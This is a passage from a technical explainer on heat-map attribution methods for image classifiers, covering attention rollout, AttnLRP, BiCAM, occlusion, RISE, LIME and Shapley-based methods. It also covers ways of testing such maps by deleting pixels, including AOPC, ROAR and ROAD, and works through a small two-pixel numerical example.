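Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer network that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word with a blank and measured the effect on the prediction. These effects had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with the last layer's raw attention and 0.71 with rollout. But on a larger network that classifies film reviews, raw attention and rollout each had a correlation of only about 0.1 with the gradients.

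### Why attention is not contribution

Rollout gives a better account of where information went, but a patch's contribution to the class score depends on its value as well as its attention weight. Suppose the class token gives two patches attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Let each value be a single number, 4 for the first patch and 8 for the second, and let the class score equal the output. The patches then contribute 0.75·4 = 3 and 0.25·8 = 2, a ratio of 1.5 to 1, compared with 3 to 1 for the weights. If the second value were −8, that patch would lower the score by 2 with the same attention weight.

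Rollout also gives the same map for "husky" as for "wolf", because the attention weights do not depend on the class being explained, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out. That paper still uses rollout because the method stays close to the network's own routing of information. Rollout also ignores the dense network in each layer, so *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) interprets it as a description of the routes that attention provides, not of how the tokens' contents change.

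In rollout, the differences between tokens also tend to fade over many layers, because each row of a rollout matrix has no negative entries and adds up to 1. The differences between classes tend to fade in the same way under the positive-only rules of LRP.

In 2021, Chefer, Gur and Wolf made the map depend on the class. Their method uses LRP to assign relevance to every attention weight. It multiplies this relevance by the slope of the class score with respect to the same weight, sets negative products to zero and averages over the heads. Finally, it combines the layers as in rollout, a step that *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information* (2024) also adopts. The slopes make the map differ between classes, but it still cannot show evidence against a class.

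### Relevance through the attention layer

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) instead passes relevance backwards through the whole attention calculation. This is difficult because attention multiplies an attention weight by a value, and both depend on the image. In an ordinary layer the weights are fixed, so the relevance of each term goes to the input, but here the method has to divide it between the attention weight and the value.

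AttnLRP splits the relevance of each product equally between its two factors. In the example above, the output of 5 is the sum of two products, 3 and 2. The two values receive 1.5 and 1, and the two attention weights also receive 1.5 and 1.

The relevance of the attention weights then has to pass through the softmax. AttnLRP uses a first-order Taylor expansion at the actual input, and Nishankar and colleagues give the resulting rule. With the derivatives of softmax worked out, the relevance of the comparison result z_j is

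z_j × (R_j − a_j × sum over k of R_k),

where R_j is the relevance of attention weight a_j. Comparison results of about 1.1 and 0 produce the weights 0.75 and 0.25. The first therefore receives 1.1 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 2.5) ≈ −0.41, and the second receives 0. The negative sign makes sense, because the first patch's value of 4 is below the output of 5, so paying it more attention would lower the output.

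Each z_j is itself a product of a query and a key, and each of these again receives half of the relevance. The ε rule of LRP then carries the relevance of the queries, keys and values through the weighted sums to the tokens. The two matrix products conserve relevance, apart from the small ε, but the softmax step does not. In this example, a relevance of 2.5 enters the softmax step and −0.41 leaves it. The difference belongs to the constant term of the Taylor expansion and never reaches a patch.

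An earlier method, in *XAI for Transformers* (2022), treats the attention weights as constants, so all the relevance passes through the values, which receive 3 and 2 in the example. This method is simpler and conserves the total relevance, but it leaves out why the network attended to one patch more than another. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) points out that existing LRP methods for transformers also assigned no relevance to the position codes, which breaks conservation.

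AttnLRP takes about as much computation as one backward pass, and Achtibat and colleagues tested it on vision transformers as well as language models. But its published rules are for standard attention, in which every token can attend to every other. Swin Transformers instead limit attention to windows that shift from layer to layer, and other designs replace the softmax with a linear calculation that takes less computation. Nishankar and colleagues found that the released software has no specific rules for either and uses generic ones, so they left those results blank in their 2026 comparison of architectures.

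Of the two gaps, the one for windowed attention is easier to close. Each window still uses matrix products and a softmax, so the existing rules could apply once someone has defined how relevance moves between windows. Linear attention has no softmax, so the softmax rule doesn't apply. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) proposes a more general solution, which follows the software's record of elementary operations and applies a rule to each one, whatever kind of layer it belongs to. Rollout has a similar limitation because it needs a class token and attention weights between all the tokens, and Swin has neither.

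### Keeping the negative evidence

Arranging the patch tokens in a grid lets Grad-CAM run on a transformer too. The classifier uses only the class token, so the final patch tokens have no effect on the score and their slopes are zero. Nishankar and colleagues therefore apply Grad-CAM to the input of the last block instead.

BiCAM, which Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, designed for transformers, combines attention, values and gradients. For each of the last eight layers of a twelve-layer network, it computes

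patch value · slope of the class score × attention weight,

where the slope is taken with respect to the class token's attention output in that layer. It adds the results over heads and layers, arranges them in a grid and enlarges it. There is no ReLU at any stage, so patches can have negative values. For a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, the map for "tusker" was positive on the elephant and negative on the zebra, and the map for "zebra" showed the reverse.

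A negative value means that slightly strengthening the patch's features would lower the class score. Su and Luo acknowledge that it does not mean removing the zebra would raise the elephant's score.

BiCAM also softens the attention by dividing the comparison results by 2 before applying softmax. This can change how the patches rank by contribution. In the two-patch example, the weights become about 0.63 and 0.37, and the contributions change from 3 and 2 to about 2.5 and 2.9. Su and Luo chose to divide by 2 because it gave the best overlap with objects, although stronger softening did better in their patch-removal test. BiCAM also assumes that a token in a late layer still represents the patch at its position. FAME's experiments cast doubt on the same assumption for convolutional networks.

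### A transformer built to be read patch by patch

Jeanneret and colleagues removed that assumption by changing the network. In their Hindered Transformer, or HiT, the patch tokens never attend to one another, and only the class token collects information from them. The class token also skips the dense network in each layer, so nothing mixes its contents after it has collected them. Its final value is therefore a plain sum:

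final class token = initial class token + sum over layers and patches of (attention weight × transformed patch value) + biases.

Applying the final linear classifier to each patch's terms gives that patch's contribution to the class score. HiT spreads the initial class token and the biases evenly over the patches, so the contributions add up to the score, as in CAM. But each transformed value in HiT comes from one patch, whereas a position in a CAM map can depend on much of the image.

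Changing one patch can alter the contribution of another, because the softmax makes each attention weight depend on the other patches. HiT's designers also point out that its map shows where the evidence is but not which features the network found there.

The restrictions reduce accuracy. The larger HiT model classified 75.0% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, compared with 81.1% for DeiT-B, a standard transformer. It reached 75.0% by averaging two-by-two blocks of tokens between layers, which makes the contributions coarser. Without averaging, its accuracy was 71.5%. In a smaller model, replacing the averaging with a convolution that mixes neighbouring tokens raised accuracy from 65.6% to 75.9%, but removed the separate patch contributions.

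## Removing parts of the image: occlusion, random masks, LIME and Shapley values

Gradients, relevance rules and attention maps require access to the inside of the network, and several work only with certain architectures. Another family of methods removes parts of the image, runs the network again and compares the outputs. Most of these methods work with any classifier, including one that a company offers only as an online service, but they require running it many times. An image with n parts has 2^n combinations of present and absent parts, and the methods differ mainly in which combinations they try.

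### Sliding a patch over the image

Zeiler and Fergus used occlusion, the simplest version of this approach, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). They moved a grey square across the picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. For a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the network then predicted "tennis ball". For a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map in the last convolutional layer responded to text on the car, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. A feature can therefore be strongly active without the decision depending on it.

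Occluding an image of side L with non-overlapping squares of side w takes (L/w)² runs of the classifier, plus one run on the original. Overlapping squares give a smoother map but need more runs. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) compared their method with occlusion, moving a 64-pixel square in steps of 8 pixels, which gives 441 positions on a 224-pixel image.

In the two-pixel network, let 0 stand for an absent pixel. Removing x1 lowers the score from 5 to 2. Removing x2 leaves it at 1 + 2·2 = 5, because h1 falls by 2 and 2·h2 rises by 2. The map is (3, 0), which accounts for only 3 of the 5 points. It assigns 0 to x2, although the score is 2 when x2 is the only pixel present.

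Removing one part at a time measures each part's effect only while all the others are present. If a photograph shows two dogs and either is enough for the class "dog", covering one changes nothing, so both get a value of zero. Evidence that works only jointly can also be missed. Suppose the network needs any two of a dog's eyes, ears and muzzle. Removing one still leaves a sufficient pair, so all three get zero. If the network needs both of two parts, removing either one lowers the score from 1 to 0, so the two values add up to 2 and overstate the parts' combined effect.

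### RISE: averaging over random masks

RISE removes many parts at once. It starts with a grid of 7 by 7 cells and switches each cell on or off at random with equal probability. It then enlarges the grid smoothly to slightly more than the size of the image and crops it at a random position. Multiplying the image by this mask dims the switched-off areas to black. The network computes the class probability for each masked image, and the value of pixel i is

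(sum over masks of probability × mask value at i) / (number of masks × average mask value).

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that, apart from the soft edges of the masks, this is the average prediction over the images in which the pixel is visible. Petsiuk and colleagues chose coarse masks because switching each pixel on or off separately would require many more samples, and the resulting speckle can make a network's output vary erratically.

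The two-pixel network has four masked versions, with scores of 0 (both pixels removed), 5 (only x1 present), 2 (only x2 present) and 5 (both present). If we use scores instead of probabilities, x1 gets (5 + 5)/2 = 5 and x2 gets (2 + 5)/2 = 3.5. A third pixel with no effect would get 3, the average score over all the masks. RISE therefore doesn't satisfy conservation, and only the differences between pixels in a map are meaningful. Subtracting the average score when the pixel is hidden removes this offset and gives 5 − 1 = 4 for x1 and 3.5 − 2.5 = 1 for x2.

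Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per image for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50, but some maps still had noisy backgrounds. In a photograph of several sheep, ResNet-50 also detected a cow. The map for "cow" highlighted the only black sheep, and the researchers suggest that the training data contained few black sheep.

### LIME: a linear model of image segments

LIME, introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, first divides the image into segments of similar neighbouring pixels, known as superpixels. It greys out random sets of segments, runs the network on each altered image and fits a linear model to the results:

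g = w0 + w1·z1 + w2·z2 + …,

where z is 1 for a visible segment and 0 for a grey one. The weights are the explanation. The fit minimises the squared differences between g and the network's output, and altered images that are closer to the original count for more. A sample at distance D has the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where the user chooses σ. To keep the explanation readable, LIME selects a limited number of segments, ten in one of the paper's image examples, before it calculates the final weights.

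For the two-pixel network, a fit that counts all four versions equally gives weights of 4 and 1. As the version with both pixels removed counts for less, the weights approach 3 and 0, the result of single removal. The choice of σ can therefore change the explanation considerably. The linear model also cannot match all four scores. When all four versions count equally, each of its predictions is off by 0.5. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring this error on the samples and showing it to the user, a useful warning that most heat maps lack.

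Hiding segments cannot explain every decision. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", a decision based on a tint that is not in any particular segment. The explanation also depends on how the segmentation program divides the image. In *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019), different segmentation methods led to different explanations of the same malaria classifier. *LIMEcraft* (2021) adds that noise in an image changes the segments and therefore the areas that LIME marks, and it lets users draw the segments by hand.

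In 2016, LIME took around ten minutes to explain one prediction of Google's Inception network. On current hardware, Nishankar and colleagues measured averages of 1.5 seconds for LIME, 0.7 seconds for RISE and 11 seconds for occlusion, compared with 0.03 seconds for Grad-CAM. These times depend heavily on settings such as the number of masks and the step size.

### Searching for the best mask

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, search for one good mask instead of averaging over random ones. Their mask has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 blurs it heavily. The search minimises

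λ × (total amount removed) + (class probability of the masked image),

so it looks for the smallest deletion that destroys the prediction. It takes 300 steps, each with a forward and a backward pass. The backward pass needs the network's gradient, so outputs alone are not enough for this method.

An unrestricted search for a mask tends to exploit the network's quirks. In one picture, the mask added swirls along the rim of a cup, and in another it made sharp marks in the sky instead of deleting the pole it was supposed to find. To prevent this, Fong and Vedaldi optimise a coarse mask of 28 by 28 values, penalise abrupt changes in it and shift it randomly by a few pixels during the search. The search starts from a blurred circle in the middle of the image, which may favour objects at the centre.

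This kind of mask is easy to check because it describes an actual edit to the image. For a picture of chocolate sauce, the mask covered the spoon instead of the jar, and blurring the spoon by hand lowered the probability more than blurring the jar. For a truck, another method had highlighted the back bumper, but blurring the bumper raised the probability from 0.72 to 0.85.

Fong and Vedaldi also describe the opposite search, for the smallest part of the image that preserves the prediction. The two searches can give different masks that are both correct. If either of two dogs is enough for the prediction, the deletion mask has to cover both, while the preservation mask needs to keep only one.

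### Shapley values

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. For images, the members are pixels or regions, and the proceeds are the class score. Imagine adding the parts to an empty image one by one. A part's Shapley value is the change in the score when it is added, averaged over all possible orders. In Teneggi, Luster and Sulam (2022), in *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations*, the formula for part i is

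φ_i = sum over all sets S without i of [|S|!·(n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S and i) − f(S)],

where |S| is the number of parts in S and f(S) is the score when only those parts are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i.

The pixels in the two-pixel network can be ordered in two ways, which match the two step-by-step paths tried with integrated gradients. The contributions of x1 and x2 are (5, 0) if x1 comes first and (3, 2) if x2 does. The Shapley values are the averages, (5 + 3)/2 = 4 for x1 and (0 + 2)/2 = 1 for x2. DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule gave the same map.

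| Method | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one pixel at a time | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| RISE, using scores | 5 | 3.5 | 8.5 |
| LIME, counting all versions equally | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Shapley values | 4 | 1 | 5 |

LIME and Shapley values agree here because there are only two inputs. With more inputs, they generally differ. Shapley values also solve the earlier puzzles by giving each of the two dogs half the credit, and the eyes, ears and muzzle a third each.

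Shapley values add up to the score, give zero to parts that never matter, give equal values to interchangeable parts and are linear in the function explained. No other rule has all four properties when each part is either present or absent. Integrated gradients also has versions of these properties, but it changes the pixels gradually, so it can give different values.

Calculating Shapley values exactly for n pixels takes 2^n runs of the classifier. Teneggi and colleagues estimate that this would take tens of trillions of years for an image of 10 by 10 pixels, at one nanosecond per run. SHAP, a widely used set of methods by Lundberg and Lee, therefore relies on approximations. One of them, KernelSHAP, fits a linear model like LIME's but weights the samples so that the fit estimates Shapley values. Others build on integrated gradients or DeepLIFT and need access to the network's internals.

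### Dividing the image into a tree of regions

h-Shap, a method by Teneggi and colleagues, reduces the number of runs by starting with large regions and dividing only those that matter. It cuts the image into quadrants and computes their exact Shapley values, which takes 2⁴ = 16 runs. It then divides each quadrant whose value is above a threshold into four, and repeats this until the regions reach a minimum size. For k relevant regions in an image of n pixels, h-Shap needs at most 16·k·log₄(n) runs. One relevant pixel in a 1,024 by 1,024 image would take at most 160 runs.

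The final map divides the credit equally among the relevant regions. This gives exact Shapley values if any relevant region alone is enough to make the answer positive. A network that detects malaria parasites in a blood smear roughly fits this condition, because one infected cell makes the whole image positive. The condition fails when the regions become smaller than the object. On the malaria images, patches of 5 by 5 pixels were too small for the network to recognise a piece of a cell, and the map failed. Objects that cross the border between quadrants can also cause errors.

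Teneggi and colleagues tested h-Shap on geometric shapes, blood smears and traffic lights. It was 10 to 100 times faster than the other Shapley-based methods and matched the marked objects better. All three tasks were set up to suit h-Shap's condition, so these results are weak evidence of how it would perform in ordinary classification with many categories.

PartitionSHAP, another member of the SHAP family, repeatedly splits the image in half to form a tree of regions. It computes Owen values, which resemble Shapley values but add regions in other branches of the tree only as a whole. If a region consists of halves A and B, the effect of A is the average of its effects with B absent and with B present. When the method later divides A, it still treats B as one block. Fully dividing an image into 32 regions takes about 680 classifier runs, compared with more than four billion for exact Shapley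 values.

Straight cuts rarely follow the outlines of objects. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, build the tree from the image instead. Starting with single pixels, their method keeps merging the pair of neighbouring regions with the smallest value of

(squared colour range) × area × √perimeter,

until one region covers the whole image. It then works down the tree, dividing the regions with the most credit first. Each division takes two runs, and the user sets a total budget, such as 100 or 1,000 runs.

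Rashid and colleagues found that their maps followed objects more closely than those from straight cuts. They also tested an artificial model whose score was the visible fraction of the object, so the right answer was known. ShapBPT did better on this test at every budget, but its colour-based tree has an advantage when the right answer is an object's outline. In a study with 20 people, ShapBPT's map was the favourite in 51% of the rankings and Grad-CAM's in 33%. The sharp borders in ShapBPT's maps come from the photograph's colours, so they don't show that the network used those borders.

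Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026) later reported less favourable results on ImageNet in *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*. When they deleted each map's pixels from highest-ranked to lowest, ResNet-50's average class probability was 0.125 with ShapBPT and 0.066 with PartitionSHAP, where lower is better. ShapBPT did better on grids of four photographs, placing 84% of its positive credit in the right photograph, compared with 75% for PartitionSHAP. So a tree that follows colours can improve localisation without improving the pixel ranking.

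### Images with billions of pixels

A scan of a tissue slide can be more than 100,000 pixels wide. Covering each 224-pixel square of such an image in turn would take about 200,000 runs of the classifier. Danese and colleagues' method, WaFR, avoids most of these runs by using a tree search that does not compute Shapley values.

WaFR divides the slide into 16 regions and removes them one at a time. If removing a region lowers the score by more than a quarter of the largest drop at that level, WaFR splits that region into four. The search continues down to patches of 224 pixels, and each split requires four runs. WaFR then applies 127 random masks and fits a linear model to rank the areas that the search did not divide.

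The slides in the experiment had between 1.0 and 5.5 billion pixels, and WaFR needed a median of 176 runs. The table compares the computation needed for one slide and the accuracy over all the slides with tumours. WaFR needed more runs than usual for that one slide. Accuracy is the chance that a map ranks a tumour patch above a nearby patch without tumour, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Runs on one slide | Seconds | Accuracy |
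|---|---|---|---|
| WaFR | 458 | 6.3 | 0.949 |
| h-Shap | 27,968 | 255 | 0.922 |
| PartitionSHAP | 500 | 2.4 | 0.736 |
| Occlusion | 50 | 0.6 | 0.625 |

The difference in accuracy between WaFR and h-Shap was not statistically significant, so the clear gain is in speed. RISE took almost eleven hours on the same slide, and ShapBPT would have needed 1.8 terabytes of memory. Grad-CAM, which uses the network's internals, located the tumours better than WaFR.

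WaFR's search removes one region at a time, so it has the same weakness as occlusion. If either of two distant tumours is enough for a positive result, removing one may change the score very little, and the search may not divide either region, as Danese and colleagues acknowledge. In a test with up to 16 targets, WaFR found at least 95% of them, but each target added separately to the score, so none was redundant. The Shapley values in h-Shap can give credit to both tumours, which is partly why h-Shap needs more runs.

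### What to put in the gap

A network normally needs a value for every pixel, so removing a region means replacing its pixels with other values. RISE uses black, LIME uses grey, and h-Shap uses the average of the training images. This choice affects the result, as the choice of baseline does for integrated gradients. If we replace removed pixels in the two-pixel network with 1 instead of 0, x1 does not change, and replacing x2 leaves the score at 5. Single removal then gives (0, 0) instead of (3, 0).

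The type of fill affects what the test measures. Blurring an orange removes its texture but leaves its colour, so the output of a network that relies on colour will hardly change. Petsiuk and colleagues found blur a poor way to remove small regions, because a good classifier can often infer the missing detail from the surroundings.

A fill can also create misleading evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that if only an oval part of a picture is visible on a plain background, the classifier may call it a balloon. Networks learn from ordinary photographs, so a change in the score may reflect the strange new image more than the loss of the region. Fong and Vedaldi saw this problem more with plain colours and noise than with blur, because the first two create sharp contrasts.

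Repeating the removal with another fill partly checks whether the result depends on the fill. Fong and Vedaldi used blur to find their masks, simplified them to plain regions and applied them to 5,000 images with blur, a constant colour or noise as the fill. The class probability fell quickly with all three, so on average the masks' effect did not depend on one particular fill.

In principle, the replacement could be whatever might plausibly appear there, given the rest of the image. Teneggi and colleagues note that this is hard to calculate, and that their simpler average is strictly justified only for linear models with independent inputs. A generative network can paint in realistic content, but this again changes what the method measures. If the rest of a dog is still visible, the network will probably paint a missing ear back in, and the ear will get little credit even if the classifier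 relies on it.

Danese and colleagues fill each region with the average colours of large blocks of the same image, which keeps the coarse colours but removes detail. On photographs of industrial defects, the search took 98 runs with this fill, down from 143 with plain grey, and about 9 percentage points more of the credit fell in the box around the defect. On the tissue slides, the fill made no difference. That classifier works on separate tiles and discards any that do not contain enough tissue, so a fully masked tile is left out of the input.

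## Testing heat maps by deleting pixels

The methods described so far produce at least four different heat maps for the two-pixel network: (5, 0), (3, 2), (4, 1) and (3, 0). Nobody can work out the right map for a real classifier by hand, so researchers usually test maps against the network's behaviour. If a map correctly marks the pixels that matter, deleting them should quickly lower the class score. This test can check a map from any method, including occlusion, which itself deletes pixels to produce its map.

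### The procedure

1. Rank the regions of the image from the highest value in the heat map to the lowest.
2. Replace the top region with something uninformative, run the network and record the class score.
3. Replace the next region as well, and continue down the ranking.
4. Plot the scores against the number of regions removed and measure the area under the curve.

In the two-pixel network, a pixel is removed by setting it to 0. Removing x1 and then x2 gives the scores 5, 2 and 0. Their average, which serves as the area, is 2.33. Removing x2 first gives 5, 5 and 0, which average 3.33. A lower area is better here, so a map should rank x1 above x2.

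Samek and colleagues developed this test for colour photographs in 2015, extending an earlier version by Bach and colleagues that flipped black and white pixels. The procedure became known as pixel flipping. They measured the area over the curve instead, so higher is better:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × sum over k = 0 … L of [f(original image) − f(image after k removals)],

averaged over all images, where L is the number of removals. For the two-pixel network, this gives (0 + 3 + 5)/3 = 2.67 with x1 first and 1.67 with x2 first.

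The researchers replaced squares of 9 by 9 pixels with random colours, reasoning that a region is highly relevant if arbitrary changes to it lower the classifier's score. They replaced 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image, in 5,040 images from each of three photograph collections, and repeated the random filling ten times. LRP did best on all three collections, followed by deconvolution and then the gradient. On one collection, which differed from the classifier's training images, the gradient maps did worse than a random ranking. The comparison gave the field a numerical measure to debate, though some of its authors had helped develop LRP.

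They also found that the AOPC rose with accuracy during a network's training on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. The AOPC therefore depends on the classifier as well as the attribution method, which makes maps from different networks hard to compare.

Most papers now use two scores, deletion and insertion, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced with RISE. Deletion sets the highest-ranked pixels to zero, often 1% of the image at a time, and measures the area under the class-probability curve, so a lower score is better. Insertion starts from a blurred copy and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a higher score is better. Equal steps fail on very large images because the evidence may cover less than 0.01% of the area and disappear in the first step. Danese and colleagues therefore start with much smaller steps and gradually increase them.

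### Most important first or least important first

Another test removes the least important regions first, and a good map keeps the score high for as long as possible. If this test and insertion use the same fill, they pass through the same images in opposite order, as *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) works out formally. In the two-pixel network, removing x2 first gives scores of 5, 5 and 0, and inserting x1 first gives 0, 5 and 5. The published scores differ mainly because deletion normally uses black and insertion uses blur.

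The two removal orders test different things. Suppose an image shows two dogs, either of which is enough for the classifier to predict "dog", and a map marks only one of them. Removing the least important pixels first makes this map look good, because the marked dog stays until the end, but removing the most important first makes it look bad, because the other dog keeps the score up.

Many papers therefore report the difference between the two areas. Su and Luo did this for BiCAM, their signed method for vision transformers. They zeroed the 196 patches of each ImageNet picture one by one, in both orders. They compared BiCAM with three other methods, including AG-CAM, which also combines attention with gradients.

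| Method | Least important first (higher is better) | Most important first (lower is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiCAM | 0.5478 | 0.1654 | 0.3824 |
| AG-CAM | 0.5298 | 0.1607 | 0.3691 |
| LRP | 0.5140 | 0.1736 | 0.3404 |
| Attention rollout | 0.4739 | 0.2053 | 0.2685 |

BiCAM has the largest difference, but AG-CAM is slightly better when the most important patches are deleted first. BiCAM's lead comes entirely from deleting the least important patches first. That makes sense because BiCAM keeps negative values, so it can rank evidence against the class last, where a method without signs can only put patches that seem irrelevant. BiCAM did better in both orders on photographs containing two classes of object, which have more opposing evidence to find.

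### The test checks only the order

The maps (5, 0), (3, 2), (3, 0) and (4, 1) all rank x1 above x2, so they all get the same deletion score of 2.33, the best possible for the two-pixel network. They get the same score even though two of them give x2 no credit and the other two give it some. Even (100, 99) would get 2.33. A good deletion score therefore supports the ranking in a map but not the size of its values, and we can't use it to decide which rule for dividing credit is right.

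Sometimes no single ranking of regions gives the best set to keep at every size. Suppose a ball alone raises the score for "dog" by 1, while an ear and a muzzle raise it by 3 together but not at all separately. The best single region to keep is the ball, but the best pair is the ear and the muzzle. Møller and colleagues prove that the ranking with the best area also gives the best set of every size if each best set contains all the smaller best sets, a condition this example doesn't meet.

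Other scores, such as faithfulness correlation, do use the attribution values. Faithfulness correlation removes random sets of pixels and checks whether the sets with more total attribution cause larger drops in the output. Nishankar and colleagues applied it to 13 attribution methods and eight networks, and every average lay between −0.072 and 0.085, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The differences between methods were not statistically significant (p = 0.57). But each random set contained only 224 pixel values, less than half a percent of the image, and to save time they used 20 sets per image instead of the usual 100. Such small deletions may barely affect the output, so the result is stronger evidence against the common settings than against the idea behind the score.

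### Missing evidence or an unfamiliar image

The main objection to all these tests is that the score may fall because the damaged image is unlike the training photographs, even if the holes cover nothing important.

A deletion score means little unless it is compared with the score of a random ranking. When Danese and colleagues tested 13 attribution methods on VGG16, a random ranking had a deletion score of 0.090, which was better than 11 of them. This is probably because random deletion scatters small holes over the whole picture, which disrupts the network quickly. The same random ranking had the worst insertion score, 0.239, presumably because scattered pixels are just as disruptive when the test adds them to a blurred image.

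*Back to the Baseline* measured how unfamiliar the altered images were by comparing the network's internal features for each image with those for its nearest training image. On ResNet-50, about 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data. Most of the deletion score came from more familiar images, but the methods' deletion rankings varied greatly with the fill. Their insertion rankings varied less, which the paper attributes to the unfamiliar starting image. With any fill, a map scores well if it quickly restores something recognisable.

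In the two-pixel network, the choice of fill can reverse the result. If brightness runs from 0 to 2 and white replaces the removed pixels, removing x1 first gives scores of 5, 10 and 10, while removing x2 first gives 5, 5 and 10. The map that ranks x2 on top now has the smaller area under the curve. With a grey fill, the score stays at 5 throughout and all maps tie.

Even a linear model has this problem. Setting a pixel to zero changes the score by the pixel's value times its weight, so *Back to the Baseline* proves that the order given by gradient times input is the best for deletion. If the test adds random noise to the pixels instead, their original values no longer matter, and the best order depends only on the weights. (The paper concludes that the plain gradient is then optimal, but its proof uses noise that is always positive. Such noise raises the score most at the largest weights,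 so the best order is actually the reverse of the gradient's.)

None of the 11 fills in the study both removed information well and kept the images familiar. The paper proposes generating a fill for each network, an image that makes the features entering its final layer all close to zero. This fill balanced the two goals better than the others, though a trade-off between them remained.

### Retraining after removal: ROAR

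Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, answered the objection with a test called ROAR (remove and retrain). It replaces the highest-ranked pixels in every training and test image with the average colour, then trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images. Because the new network has trained on images altered in this way, a drop in its accuracy should mean that the replaced pixels held useful information.

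Retraining had a large effect. Networks retrained after 90% of the pixels were deleted at random still classified 63.5% of ImageNet test images correctly, compared with 76.7% on intact images. Gradient maps, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than random rankings in this test. VarGrad and a version of SmoothGrad that averages squared slopes did clearly better.

But ROAR tests a different model from the one the maps explain. A classifier might recognise a bird species only by its beak, and a map might correctly highlight the beak. Once the beaks are deleted, the new network can learn to use the feathers, and its accuracy may hardly fall. ROAR would then give a correct map a poor score. It measures how much information about the class was only in the deleted pixels, which depends on the dataset as much as on the original classifier. It also takes a lot of computation,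 since it requires training new networks for every attribution method and every level of deletion.

### Filling the holes better: ROAD

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) identified another flaw. The shape of the deleted area can reveal the class. If a map neatly outlines a bird, deleting the highlighted pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole, and a retrained network can learn to recognise the hole. Accuracy then stays high, and the map scores poorly even though it highlighted the bird correctly.

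Their alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), makes the holes hard to see by replacing each deleted pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. Many of the neighbours are missing too, so the program solves a system of linear equations for all the missing pixels at once. The original network can then classify the filled images without retraining, using up to 99% less computation than ROAR. Rong and colleagues also found that, with this fill, the rankings of methods were more consistent whether they removed the most or the least important pixels first.

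ROAD tests the model being explained, but its fill, like blur, preserves broad areas of colour, so it removes little evidence from a network that relies on colour. Filling the deleted areas with a generative model can restore the evidence. *Back to the Baseline* gives the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow around them. A faithful map highlights the snow, but when those pixels are deleted, the generative model fills the gap with more snow.

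### Training the network to accept deletions

In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) trained a classifier on images with missing patches. They then explained and tested that same classifier, so the test images resembled its training images and the heat maps described the model being tested. The test deletes one patch at a time and checks whether patches with more attribution cause larger drops in the output. Because it compares rankings of patches within each network, its results can be compared between networks. They used it to evaluate 23 attribution methods.

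A user with an existing classifier has to modify it before running this test, and the modified classifier may rely on different evidence. Deleting single patches also handles redundant evidence poorly, as occlusion does. If an image shows two dogs and either is enough for the classifier's decision, the test doesn't support a map that credits both. The score therefore tends to favour methods whose values resemble the effects of removing single patches.

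### Do the variants agree?

The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) compares how ROAR, ROAD, insertion and deletion rank heat-map methods and finds that the rankings usually differ. It also describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong map that outperformed leading methods on existing scores.

*Back to the Baseline* tested 12 methods with 10 fills and found that the difference between the least-first and most-first areas was about as unstable as the separate scores, although an earlier study had found that the difference gave steadier rankings across fills. BiCAM's result of 0.3824 was measured with patches set to zero, so another fill might change the order in the table.

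In Danese and colleagues' 2026 comparison on ResNet-50, PartitionSHAP had the best deletion score, RISE the best insertion score, and their own method, WaFR, the best ROAD score, though they computed ROAD for only eight methods. Some margins were tiny, such as RISE's 0.736 against PartitionSHAP's 0.734 on insertion. The scores conflict more seriously for Occlusion, which did worse than a random ranking on deletion (0.192 against 0.152) but far better on insertion (0.655 against 0.352). Removing two components from WaFR improved its deletion score by 0.012 but worsened its ROAD score by 0.019, so a developer could reach opposite conclusions about whether to keep them, depending on the score used.

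Changing the fill or the network can alter the outcome. *MambaLIFT* (2026) introduces a method related to DeepLIFT for VMamba, a family of image networks that use neither convolution nor standard attention as their main operation. The method had the best average on 1,000 test images for both VMamba networks in the study when the average colour replaced the deleted pixels. With a blurred fill, it no longer led on both. Nishankar and colleagues tried a score that compares attribution values with changes in the output as pixels are removed step by step. Grad-CAM's score was positive on ResNet-50 (0.229) but negative on the transformer MaxViT-S (−0.093).

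The curve can also track different quantities. *Learn to Rank* (2026) reports accuracy curves alongside deletion and insertion. Accuracy changes only when a prediction becomes right or wrong, so a large fall in the class probability does not change it if that class still has the highest probability.

Møller and colleagues train a second network to produce maps with the best possible insertion or deletion area. Once trained, it explains an image quickly because it needs no separate search. Its high scores on these measures mainly confirm that the training worked, so its results on other tests are more informative. The researchers also report that the maps change little when the input changes slightly, and that they pass a test in which the classifier's weights are randomised.

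## Testing heat maps where the right answer is partly known

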